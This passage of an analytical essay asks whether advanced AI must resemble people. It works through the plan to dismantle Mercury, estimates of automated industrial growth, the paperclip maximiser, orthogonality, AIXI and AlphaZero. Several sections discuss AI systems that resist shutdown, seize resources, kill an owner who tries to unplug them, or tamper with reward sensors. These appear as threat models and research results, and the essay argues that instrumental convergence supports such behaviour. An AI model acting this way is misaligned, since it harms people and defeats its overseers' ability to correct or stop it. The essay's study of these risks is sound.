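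Allowing for the assumed losses multiplies this by thirty, which still comes to only about 40 hours of sunlight. The decades go on building up enough equipment to use it. Suppose the project starts with $10^{9}$ kg of machinery, a million tonnes, and grows until it has turned all of Mercury into more machinery:

$$\log_2\frac{3.3\times 10^{23}}{10^{9}}\approx 48\ \text{doublings}$$

Armstrong and Sandberg do not state a doubling time, but 48 doublings in 31 years works out at one every eight months or so. They remark that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works. That is true of the starting size, since beginning with a thousandth of the machinery adds only ten doublings. It is not true of the time each doubling takes. They themselves describe a self-replicating probe designed by Robert Freitas in 1980, which weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to copy itself. Mercury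 is 59 doublings away from one such probe, or about 30,000 years. (The comparison is a little unfair to Freitas, because his probe spent most of that time slowly accumulating fuel.)

The end of the schedule looks less believable than the beginning. Mercury's radius is about 2,440 km, so if most of the planet is removed in four years, the surface has to retreat by roughly a kilometre a day while the mines and launchers are standing on it. The growth curve doesn't account for this. Long before the last doubling, crowding on the shrinking planet would limit growth, as the carrying capacity $K$ does in the logistic equation.

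### Getting rid of the heat

Heat limits the plan sooner. Machines on Mercury turn some of the energy they receive into heat, and in a vacuum the planet can lose heat only by radiating it. A perfect radiator of area $A$ at temperature $T$ gives off

$$P=\sigma A T^{4},\qquad \sigma=5.67\times 10^{-8}\ \text{W}\,\text{m}^{-2}\,\text{K}^{-4}$$

Suppose that the machines are very good, and that heat released on the planet amounts to only 1% of the binding energy, or $1.8\times 10^{28}$ joules. Mercury's surface area is $7.4\times 10^{13}$ square metres. At 1,000 K, which is about 730 °C and already a harsh temperature for machinery, the whole surface radiates $4.2\times 10^{18}$ watts, so shedding the heat takes

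$$\frac{1.8\times 10^{28}}{4.2\times 10^{18}}\approx 4.3\times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds}\approx 136\ \text{years}$$

This estimate is generous to the plan, because the surface shrinks as the work goes on and 1% is a very small loss. If the nine-tenths of the energy not used for lifting all became heat on Mercury, the wait would be 900 times as long. A surface at 2,000 K would radiate heat sixteen times as fast as one at 1,000 K, but 2,000 K is around the melting point of the iron and rock the machines stand on.

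*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* makes the same objection by supposing that the Sun's whole output reaches Mercury, which would heat the surface to about 97,000 K. No known material stays solid much above 4,000 K. The plan needs less than the Sun's whole output, since in the hand calculation the swarm covers less than 1% of the available sphere by the time Mercury is fully dismantled. But temperature scales with the fourth root of power, so the surface would still reach roughly 20,000 K if all the delivered energy became heat there.

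Armstrong and Sandberg worry that the planet's core would be hard to cool, and suggest using its heat to help power the project. That would help only up to a point, because a heat engine must release some of its heat to something colder, and the only cold thing nearby is space. Burying the heat does not work well either. Mercury could absorb a lot of heat spread evenly through the planet, but at the rate the blog gives for silicate rock, heat would travel down only about 25 metres in a decade.

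Replying to critics some years later, one of the paper's authors conceded that waste heat might slow down concentrated mining and said that he now preferred much lighter collectors made of foil. The largest asteroids could supply enough material for these, so Mercury would not have to be dismantled. A rough mass estimate supports this. A film of iron a thousandth of a millimetre thick, covering the whole sphere at Mercury's distance, would have a mass of about $3.3\times 10^{20}$ kg, not counting struts and generators. That is a thousandth of Mercury's mass and about a seventh of the asteroid belt's. Small bodies are also easier to cool, since they have more surface for their mass and much less gravity to work against.

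Taking the thousandth from Mercury would work too. Removing a small fraction $\alpha$ of a planet takes about $\tfrac{5}{3}\alpha$ of its binding energy, so this would take 600 times less energy than dismantling all of Mercury. If 1% of that smaller amount became heat, it would take 83 days to radiate away at 1,000 K. Mercury would lose roughly the top kilometre of its surface. This would still be planetary engineering, if only because a swarm that caught most of the Sun's light would leave the Earth in the dark.

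Other proposals keep the original aim. One is to toss rock a few hundred metres up for passing satellites to catch, so that most of the heat is released in the satellites. Another is to build rings around the planet to hold extra radiators. The blog's suggestion of boiling Mercury away with mirrors, which it works out using the 97,000 K figure, is less promising. Mirrors cannot heat anything above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 K, because heat would then be flowing unaided from a colder body to a hotter one. An iron atom at 5,800 K moves at about 1,500 metres per second on average, but needs about 4,300 to escape. Some critics have wrongly used the same law against the whole Mercury plan. The collectors in that plan first turn sunlight into electricity or a beam, releasing their waste heat out in the swarm, and energy in either form can be concentrated as much as the equipment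 can withstand.

So 31 years looks much too fast for removing the whole planet, and centuries or longer seems more realistic unless someone finds a very good way to cool it. Removing only part of it might take decades. Any designer would face these objections, whatever its psychology.

### How fast industry can copy itself

The plan also assumes that machines can build more machines without people. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought labels a rough note, examines how fast that could happen on Earth. It predicts that AI will first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold, then run fully automated factories, and eventually use machines built on a very small scale. It estimates a doubling time of about a year for the automated factories, assuming today's physical technology and cheap, abundant AI labour.

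Forethought reaches this estimate in two ways. American manufacturing has about $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings and produces $2.6 trillion of value a year (the note prints billions, apparently by mistake), so it could in principle replace itself in about two years, and better management could shorten this. The second method starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. Working day and night, it might do $240,000 worth of labour a year and pay for itself in five months. The need to build new factories, and to build them quickly, lengthens this to between one and two years, but replacing human planners and managers with cheap AI labour shortens it to a year or less. The note's appendix gives a more cautious final estimate of "a few years". As a speed limit for much later technology, Forethought points to fruit flies, which can double in days, and rats, which take about six weeks.

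A more detailed estimate appeared in 2026. It is sometimes associated with Forethought, which interviewed its author for a podcast, but it is the work of Binder, who is a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses government tables that record what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. If people consume nothing and industry reinvests everything, the outputs must satisfy

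$$x = Ax + Dx + g\,Bx$$

Here $x$ lists the output of every industry, $A$ gives the goods each one uses up, $D$ the replacement of worn-out equipment, and $B$ the stock of equipment needed per unit of output. The growth rate that balances the equation is $g$, and the doubling time is $\ln 2/g$. An industry that reproduces slowly or needs a lot of equipment lowers $g$ for every industry.

With robots at $30,000 each, more expensive mining and energy, and construction delays, Binder calculates a $g$ of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, or a doubling time of 9 to 14 months. If people consume part of the output, the doubling time rises to 14 to 26 months. He assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace human labour. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, a change he expects to take several years. The economists Trammell and Korinek also find that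 fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, even without automated research.

Readers of these estimates have found several weak points:

- **Chips.** A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that advanced chips might be the bottleneck, because chip factories are so complex and take so long to build. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment required, but said that he had not investigated this in detail. He also accepted that AI needing a thousand times more computing than he assumed could be a strong drag on growth.
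- **Mines.** New mines can take more than a decade to plan and build. A defender of the 2025 note replied that slow mines need not slow the doubling, since an industry that doubles every year can open eight times as many in each three-year round.
- **Likelihood.** Someone who reposted the podcast, published as Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, wrote that Binder shows rapid growth to be possible but says very little about how likely it is.

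The last complaint seems right, and Binder's result is a ceiling under stated assumptions rather than a forecast. Current robot production is also far below what that ceiling would require. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that the supply of precision gearboxes would cap production at about 500,000 a year. If demand exploded at the end of 2027, they would expect production to reach at least 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. They leave out robots that build robots, so their figures cover the run-up to self-replicating industry, not how fast that industry would grow.

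The 48 doublings for Mercury would take 48 years at one doubling a year, or 96 years at one every two years. But the tables describe factories in the United States in 2017, with air and rivers to cool them. Mercury has neither, though its sunlight is nearly seven times as strong as the Earth's. Later in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder designs a solar power system made of thin panels that only need to last a year, and finds it could generate the energy to double itself in two or three weeks. This estimate covers only power, and he thinks robots and chips could be harder to speed up. If everything else kept pace, 48 doublings would take two or three years, but heat would stop the project long before it finished.

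### What kind of thinking the job takes

Dismantling a planet does not require a machine to do everything that people do. The essay *Weak point in most important century full automation* suggests that automating a few activities, such as making computers, solar panels, mining robots and space probes, might be enough for explosive growth. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, says that physical growth does not depend on whether AI can replace babysitters or lawyers. He also does not expect the robots to look much like people, since factories have needed hands only because their workers had them.

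The table lists the mental tasks in the Mercury plan and shows which of the four kinds of human-likeness (outward behaviour, concepts, cognitive architecture and motives) each seems to require.

| Work | What the system has to do | Human traits needed |
|---|---|---|
| Designing mines, launchers and collectors | Apply physics and chemistry in a place where nobody has built anything, then test and revise | Perhaps concepts, for such things as heat and strength |
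| Repairing faults | Work out from incomplete readings why a machine has stopped, and fix it with the parts available | Perhaps concepts, as above |
| Coordinating the swarm | Keep huge numbers of collectors from colliding or shading one another | None |
| Deciding what to build next | Choose how many of each machine to make, and when | None |
| Planning over decades | Keep a stable aim, remember what has happened and drop plans that are failing | None in particular, though it needs some form of memory |
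| Getting money, rockets and permission | Predict what people will believe, want and resist, and communicate with them | Concepts of human affairs, and usually human-like outward behaviour |

The entries are judgements about the tasks, because no machine has ever done such a job. The author who replied to critics about the heat said his main difficulty was deciding how many of each machine to build at each moment, which is the task in the fourth row. Human managers find this kind of problem hard and already use software for smaller versions of it.

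Sharing the concepts in the first two rows would make an AI only slightly like people. Any system that designs a furnace well probably has something inside it that corresponds to temperature, because temperature decides whether the furnace works. Human engineers have the concept for the same reason. This makes it hard to refute the broadest claim, that advanced AI must resemble people in at least *one* of the four respects, but it doesn't support the idea that such an AI would feel pride in the furnace.

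The system would need to look for information that might change its plans, keep going after failures and avoid wrecking its own equipment. Someone who thinks motives matter could argue that curiosity, pride and fear are what get human engineers through long and difficult projects. But a large penalty for broken launchers can make a planning program careful without any dread, and some human traits would get in the way. People get bored, for example, and a repairer on Mercury would have to fix the same jammed conveyor millions of times.

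A better argument for the opposing side is that the only engineers seen to manage projects lasting decades are humans, working in organisations with other humans. Perhaps coping with the surprises in such projects takes a general intelligence that only a brain-like design can provide. The Mercury plan cannot settle this question about architecture, because Armstrong and Sandberg assume the AI they need. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. Armstrong and Sandberg do the reverse, examining the engineering but not how capable AI might become.

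The plan involves people mainly at the start. Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, but that it would be expensive and nobody is likely to try. The rockets, factories and money all belong to someone, and many people would object to losing a planet or their sunlight. Binder doubts that regulation could hold back automated industry permanently, because whichever state or country permitted it would become far richer. That is a guess about politics, and a system that relied on it would need to predict politics fairly well.

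When a commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all the output, another compared automated industry to a player building factories on an alien planet with some unimportant native animals. If the natives have something useful, the player can trade with them, trick them, push them out or kill them. Trade and trickery depend on knowing what the other side wants. Overwhelming force depends on it much less, but a system that still needs other people's rockets doesn't have that kind of force.

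A system can model people without resembling them. A marine biologist can predict where cod will gather without sharing their drives, and a swindler can exploit a widow's loneliness without being lonely. People often predict one another by imagining themselves in the same position, which works because they are built alike. A machine without the relevant human feelings would have to learn the patterns from evidence, and the written record contains a great deal of it. A system that learned them well would probably have human concepts such as promises, insults and debts, and it might talk like a person when that was useful, but this would not make it care about keeping promises.

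The system that mines Mercury need not be the one that persuades people to support the project, either. A government or a company could do the persuading, pay for the rockets and leave the mining to a machine with no knowledge of people. The need for persuasion would also shrink as the swarm grew. In the hand calculation, ten or eleven years after the first panels start work, the collectors deliver more than 18 trillion watts, about as much power as all of humanity uses now.

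## The paperclip maximiser: capability with non-human goals

The paperclip maximiser is an imagined AI that takes planets apart for a non-human goal of its own, unlike a machine that mines Mercury for a government, whose goal comes from people. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) describes a superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists every attempt to change that goal. Bostrom supposes that well-meaning programmers create it by making a big mistake in its goal system, and that it then turns the Earth, and later more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

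Bostrom gave a harmless example alongside the paperclip maximiser. A superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal, with no wish to revolt or free itself. It would also be unlike a person, since people are rarely willing slaves.

The maximiser resembles people in having the concept of a paperclip, which it needs to count them, and it might also talk like a person if that got it more steel. So if such a machine is possible, it refutes only the narrower claim that advanced AI must have human motives.

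### Any goal with any intelligence

Nine years later, Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the assumption behind the example a name, the orthogonality thesis. This is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is close to general capability.

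He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also limits the thesis to what is logically possible. He adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy.

The main argument is that a search for good plans works the same way whatever counts as good. Route-planning software can look for the shortest route or the prettiest one, and switching between them requires a change to the number it minimises but no increase in the software's capability.

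Many people feel that a really intelligent machine would notice that paperclips are not worth all this trouble. Bostrom's reply starts from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact about what is worthwhile and still only want paperclips. Bostrom doesn't want to depend on Hume, though, so he gives three ways in which the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

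- The machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override whatever such beliefs recommend.
- High intelligence might not require acquiring those particular beliefs.
- The machine might be built so strangely that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophical commentary, notes that Bostrom's reply to critics relies on a superintelligence having overwhelming and stable final goals, and that he says only that it *could be* programmed with them.

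Bostrom also separates intelligence from a richer sense of rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, unless they fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and would presumably schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

This argument relies on a thin definition of intelligence, and a critic could fairly object to that use of the word. But a machine needs only this thin kind of intelligence to design mines and launchers, and its effect on the planet doesn't depend on whether it also deserves to be called rational or wise. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) makes the same distinction between intelligence, meaning optimising for an accepted goal, and wisdom, meaning judging whether the goal deserves to be pursued. However, it cites orthogonality as a reason for separating the two,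 so it isn't independent support for orthogonality.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis and calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic". It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its intelligence is never free of values. This seems true of organisms. Bostrom had already used a similar idea to support the thesis. He argued that an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury and its offspring because it too would have evolved, and that an AI could therefore have less human-like motives than an alien. The evolutionary argument is best read as a claim about likelihood. If training, like evolution, forms abilities and values together, developers may not be able to combine them freely, but the resulting values still need not be human.

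### A plan scored by paperclips alone

Suppose an AI runs a factory that turns 10,000 tonnes of steel a year into paperclips weighing a gram each. It compares three plans by their expected number of clips. The first is to run the factory for fifty years. The second is to take Mercury apart and make $2\times10^{23}$ kg of it into clips, using machinery that blocks the Earth's sunlight. The third is the same as the second, except that the machinery doesn't block the sunlight, which is assumed to reduce output by 1%. Each Mercury plan has a one-in-a-million chance of working and produces no clips if it fails.

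| Plan | Chance of success | Clips if it works | Expected clips | People who lose their sunlight if it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the factory | 1 | $5\times10^{11}$ | $5\times10^{11}$ | 0 |
| Mercury, Earth shaded | 0.000001 | $2\times10^{26}$ | $2\times10^{20}$ | 8 billion |
| Mercury, Earth spared | 0.000001 | $1.98\times10^{26}$ | $1.98\times10^{20}$ | 0 |

The AI picks the second plan, which beats the factory by a factor of 400 million, despite being almost certain to fail, and the third plan by 1%. The last column doesn't affect the choice. The calculation includes no dislike of people, and the AI would spare the Earth with equal indifference if doing so produced one extra clip.

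Adding human welfare to the score helps only if the weight is large enough. Let the score be

$$S=E[\text{clips}]-w\,E[\text{people harmed}]$$

where $w$ is the number of clips that one person's sunlight is worth. Shading the Earth gains $2\times10^{24}$ clips if the plan works and harms $8\times10^{9}$ people, so the AI spares them only if

$$w>\frac{2\times10^{24}}{8\times10^{9}}=2.5\times10^{14}$$

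A $w$ of a trillion clips per person would be 250 times too low, though a designer might think it very generous.

If the AI wants only $5\times10^{11}$ clips, the factory becomes the best plan on the list. But Bostrom doubts that a small target is safe in general. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could make them, check them, and then keep gathering resources to check them again. It would be maximising the probability that there really are 32, and each check raises that probability slightly, but never quite to one. This would happen only if the extra checks didn't use up anything the AI valued.

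### Different goals, similar steps

The factory AI targets Mercury because making paperclips takes matter. An AI whose goal was to build telescopes or compute digits of pi would have the same reason. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims. Bostrom argues that certain aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

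The AI researcher Omohundro (2008) had already argued that nearly all goal-seeking systems would develop what he called drives. His standard example is a chess robot, which he chose because it sounds harmless. The reasoning in the table comes mainly from *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of a conference talk, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). Many of the exceptions in the last column are Bostrom's.

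| Drive | Why it helps a chess robot | When the reason lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | A faster search wins more games in every later year | The improvement costs more than it returns |
| Consistency | Preferences that run in a circle waste money and energy | Nobody is around to exploit them |
| Keeping its goal | A robot that also valued draughts would play less chess | Others will deal only with an agent that changes its goal |
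| Self-protection | A robot without power plays no chess | The goal is complete, or a copy will carry on |
| Acquiring resources | Computing power and money buy more and better games | Rivals hold everything worth having, or the cost is too high |
| Efficiency | Each joule saved can go into more chess | The saving is too small to repay the effort |

Omohundro expects that a robot whose owner kept trying to unplug it would look for a way to stop the owner permanently, because murder would not lower its score. He compares the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a sociopath still has human motives such as vanity and boredom. Bostrom objects to the word "drive" for a similar reason, since it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people find it useful to fill in their tax returns, even though their goals differ widely, but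 nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

The list has exceptions, so it is not a set of laws. Bostrom's example for cognitive ability is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life and digests part of its own brain. An agent's goals may also give it reason to change them. Omohundro mentions an agent that adds a taste for revenge to its goals and lets its enemies see this, so that they believe its threats.

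Resource gathering depends heavily on circumstances too. Bostrom makes his strongest case for an AI with mature technology and no serious rivals. It could gain the resources of many star systems by launching one self-copying probe. This would be worthwhile even if its goal concerned only one planet, because it could at least use the resources to build better defences. An AI that could not expand into space so easily might find the effort wasteful.

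### AIXI

Bostrom's maximiser is a character in a story, and a sceptic can always suspect that some human trait has slipped into it unnoticed. AIXI is a better test, because it is a formula and anyone can inspect all of it. Marcus Hutter, who later worked out the definition of intelligence with Legg, published it in 2000. The set-up is the same as in that definition. At step $k$ the agent chooses the action

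$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\bigl[r_k+\cdots+r_m\bigr]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $m$ is the last step that counts, $U$ is a universal computer (one that can run any program), and $q$ is a program for $U$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each program $q$ is a guess about how the world works. AIXI considers every program that, given the agent's actions, would have produced what the agent has seen so far. A program's weight halves with each extra bit of length. If the agent has seen only ones, a ten-bit program that prints ones forever counts 32 times as much as a fifteen-bit program that is about to switch to zeros. The square brackets add up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima then work back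 from the last step to the present, averaging over what the world might do and assuming the agent makes the best choice each time.

AIXI's definition has no term for fear, pride or sympathy, and its reward is a number it maximises rather than a pleasure it feels. It has no built-in human concepts either, though if it operated among people, the programs that fitted its history might well contain parts corresponding to dogs or promises.

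AIXI also has no model of itself. The formula treats the agent as separate from the world that the programs describe, so AIXI cannot properly represent the fact that its own computer is an object a falling anvil could destroy. This complicates Omohundro's argument, because an agent could be extremely good at planning and still not protect itself sensibly. It has no reason to prevent being switched off unless it understands that this can happen.

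AIXI maximises reward, so it is not quite a paperclip maximiser, even if its designers give it one unit of reward for each clip that a sensor counts. Tampering with the sensor might be the easiest way to get more reward. Omohundro describes the same problem in a chess robot whose goal is to raise the number in its register of wins. He thinks designers can avoid it by defining the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. This is difficult because the robot learns about the world only through its sensors.

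Nobody can build AIXI, because the last sum runs over infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which of them will ever produce an output. Hutter also described a version restricted to programs of at most $\ell$ bits that run for at most $t$ steps, but choosing a single action takes on the order of $t\,2^{\ell}$ steps. For programs of only 1,000 bits, $2^{\ell}$ is about $10^{301}$. In 2011, Veness and colleagues built a much cruder approximation that learned simple games, including noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man.

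Much like Ned Block's imagined lookup table, AIXI refutes the claim that advanced AI must be human-like only if "must" means logical necessity. It refutes even the broadest version of that claim, since nothing in the formula resembles a person in any of the four respects, but it doesn't refute a claim about machines that could exist. An opponent can say that any real mind must take shortcuts, and that emotions are those shortcuts. Fear, for example, saves an animal from calculating the odds of danger at every rustle in the grass. AIXI is not a counterexample to this argument, because it takes no shortcuts. The opponent would still have to explain why only human shortcuts work, when Deep Blue played chess successfully using different ones.

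### Whose ambition is it?

Several critics think the maximiser is itself an anthropomorphic mistake. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), argues that fears of an AI takeover project the psychology of a dominant male onto intelligence. Natural selection made humans clever and often eager to dominate, but a designed machine could be intelligent without wanting to dominate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made much the same case in *Scientific American* in 2019, arguing that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct or impulse to dominate.

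Pinker's argument relies on something very like the orthogonality thesis. He and Bostrom agree that goals are separate from intelligence, but they disagree about the next step. Bostrom's AI has the goal of making paperclips and no desire to dominate anyone, but people are in the way of the raw material it needs. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the shortest version of the reply: if your goal is to play good chess, you should try not to be turned off, because you can't play once you are. Trying to avoid shutdown is part of planning for the goal and doesn't require ambition.

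This answers the charge that the maximiser needs a will to power, but it doesn't show that every capable AI would reason this way. The planning leads to mines and launchers only if the goal reaches far into the future. In a public exchange in 2019, the AI researcher Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is dead. LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay in operation once it has delivered the coffee, which is true of that robot. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a goal "that extends some way into the future".

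The factory AI shows how much this matters. Suppose each year of delay halves the value of a clip. Fifty years of factory output is then worth about $2\times10^{10}$ of today's clips. If the shaded Mercury plan delivered everything after 31 years, it would be worth

$$2\times10^{20}\times 2^{-31}\approx 9\times10^{10}$$

so the AI would still choose it. If it took a century, the plan would be worth about $10^{-10}$ of a clip, and the AI would stay in the steel business.

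The goal also has to stay the same. Bostrom argued in 2003 that an agent with a clear top goal will keep it, because changing it would make the current goal less likely to be achieved. But he added that people have so many competing desires that they may have no top goal, so the argument need not apply to them. It also need not apply to an AI with similarly competing desires, or to one that receives a new task every hour. Omohundro expects such systems to develop a single consistent set of preferences, because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who would pay to move from Chicago to New York, from New York to Memphis and from Memphis back to Chicago could keep moving in a circle until they ran out of money. Bostrom is less convinced, because an agent that never meets anyone ready to exploit it has little reason to remove every inconsistency.

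The doubts about whether capable AIs would have long-term goals apply less to an AI that could do planetary engineering alone, because dismantling Mercury would require it to keep an aim for decades. The doubts would apply again if many systems shared the work, each doing short tasks.

In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the writer Venkatesh Rao accuses people who fear AI of putting "super" in front of vague words for human traits, such as intelligence and intention, and treating the result as a real thing. He says they see a program look further ahead in Go and infer a growing general intelligence. By that standard, he says, a printed bus timetable thinks a thousand moves ahead. Rao argues that these words mean something only when there is something it is like to be the creature they describe. He thinks there is nothing it is like to be a program trained on scraped internet text, because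 such text isn't *about* the world in the way that an infant's sensations are. He is willing to grant more to robots with bodies.

Rao has a good point about extrapolating from one measurable skill. But a bus timetable doesn't adjust when a bus breaks down, whereas an agent that is capable in Legg and Hutter's sense would find another route. Rao could reply that only a being with experiences could be that adaptable, but most of his essay is about definitions. One of his readers agreed that imagined AIs are monsters made from human traits, with the goal-seeking magnified and the empathy removed, but pointed out that such a monster could still be a real danger.

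Eric Drexler has objected that the rational-agent model is itself anthropomorphic. His objection is harder to dismiss because economists first developed expected utility to describe people.

### From useful to likely

Recent work has focused on the gap between an aim being useful to an agent and the agent pursuing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To argue from the usefulness of power to catastrophe, someone must show that AIs will seek power, and that they will seek so much of it that humanity permanently loses control. He finds that the leading arguments do not show this.

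One result he criticises is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Put simply, the theorem is about how many goals favour each option. Suppose an agent can either shut itself down permanently or stay on and settle in one of three other states. If four different rewards are assigned to the four states in every possible order, shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the assignments, so staying on is best in the other three quarters.

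Thorstad responds by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With nine such states and three outside, the same counting argument implies that three quarters of agents would choose to count sheep forever. If so, the danger is easy to fix. But if the argument fails because a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what agents do. Counting possible minds has the same problem.

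Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He imagines an agent that has randomly generated goals and always maximises expected utility, and he defines power as having a wider range of possible results to choose from. If one option offers every result another does and extends that range in every direction, almost any such agent prefers it. This supports the usual claims that agents would seek survival and information and, to a lesser extent, resources.

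Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what random agents will choose. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second, so it chooses the first. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/3 and 1/2, so it chooses the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on the agent's goals. Tarsney adds that the uncertainty shrinks when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. An AI that could dismantle planets would be closer to that position than most agents.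 All of this assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and Tarsney is sceptical of arguments that every well-optimised agent must do so.

None of these results shows that advanced AI must have human motives. Thorstad's bank example works because he has other values that hold him back, and the paperclip maximiser by definition has none. The table of plans starts from a known goal, so it doesn't depend on a theorem about random goals. His criticism is relevant to how often developers would produce anything like the maximiser. They would have to give an AI far too little concern for people, or another goal large enough to outweigh that concern, as happened when $w$ was only a trillion. Thorstad accepts that training can instil the wrong goal. One experimental agent, trained to open chests with keys, learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he notes that such examples mostly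 involve very simple systems. When he told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model has the relevant human concepts, but weaker evidence about its motives, because a system can describe the right choice without being disposed to make it. Finding out what trained agents actually pursue requires experiments.

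Bostrom claimed that a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one with human values. This is plausible if programmers write the goal down, since "count the paperclips" is much shorter than a description of human welfare. It is less plausible for neural networks, because nobody writes down their goals and they learn from whatever examples and rewards their developers can supply. A goal that takes one line to state might be very hard to train reliably. So the thought experiment makes a good case, if the arguments for orthogonality hold, that a highly capable AI *could* have no human motives, but it gives little reason to think that such an AI is more likely than a human-like one. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, people use paperclips as the example partly because nobody is likely to build an AI with that goal.

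## AlphaZero: skill learned without human examples

AlphaZero is a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, with no human games in its training. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, introduced it in December 2017. Unlike the paperclip maximiser and AIXI, which are only theoretical, AlphaZero lets researchers examine what a real machine learns internally without human examples, at least for board games. If human-like concepts come only from human data, AlphaZero should have none.

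### Learning from the rules

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The network takes in a position and gives every possible move a probability, which is a guess about which moves deserve attention. It also outputs a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and 1 a win.

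The search then runs 800 simulated continuations for each move in training. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far and that it has seldom tried. Suppose the network gives a capture 60% and a quiet move 5%. The first simulations mostly follow the capture, but if they lead to bad positions, the search shifts to other moves. By the end it might have tried the quiet move 500 times and the capture 200 times. Dividing these counts by 800 gives a second set of move probabilities, $\pi$, in which the quiet move has 62.5%.

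AlphaZero plays both sides of the game in this way. Its weights start out random, so its first games are nearly random too. When a game ends with result $z$, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term measures how far the network's estimate was from the game's actual result. If the estimate was 0.4 and the game was lost, this term is 1.96. The second term grows as the network's move probabilities $p$ get further from the search's, so in this example training would raise the quiet move's probability from 5% towards 62.5%. The last term keeps the weights from growing too large. The search usually plays a little better than the network alone, so training the network to match the search improves it, and the improved network then makes the search better.

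DeepMind repeated this for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, and used 5,000 specialised chips just to produce the games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with two draws, and beat AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that had learned only Go, by 60 to 40.

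The first program in this family, AlphaGo, learned partly from records of human games before it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games in 2017, and AlphaZero dropped the features specific to Go. MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, went further by learning its own model of what its moves would lead to. Volunteers rebuilt AlphaZero as the open-source program Leela Chess Zero, which was still competing at the highest level of computer chess in 2023, according to *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

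*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that it is possible to be "general *and* strong". "General" here means only that the same learning method worked for three board games. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network cannot play Go.

### How it differs from a human player

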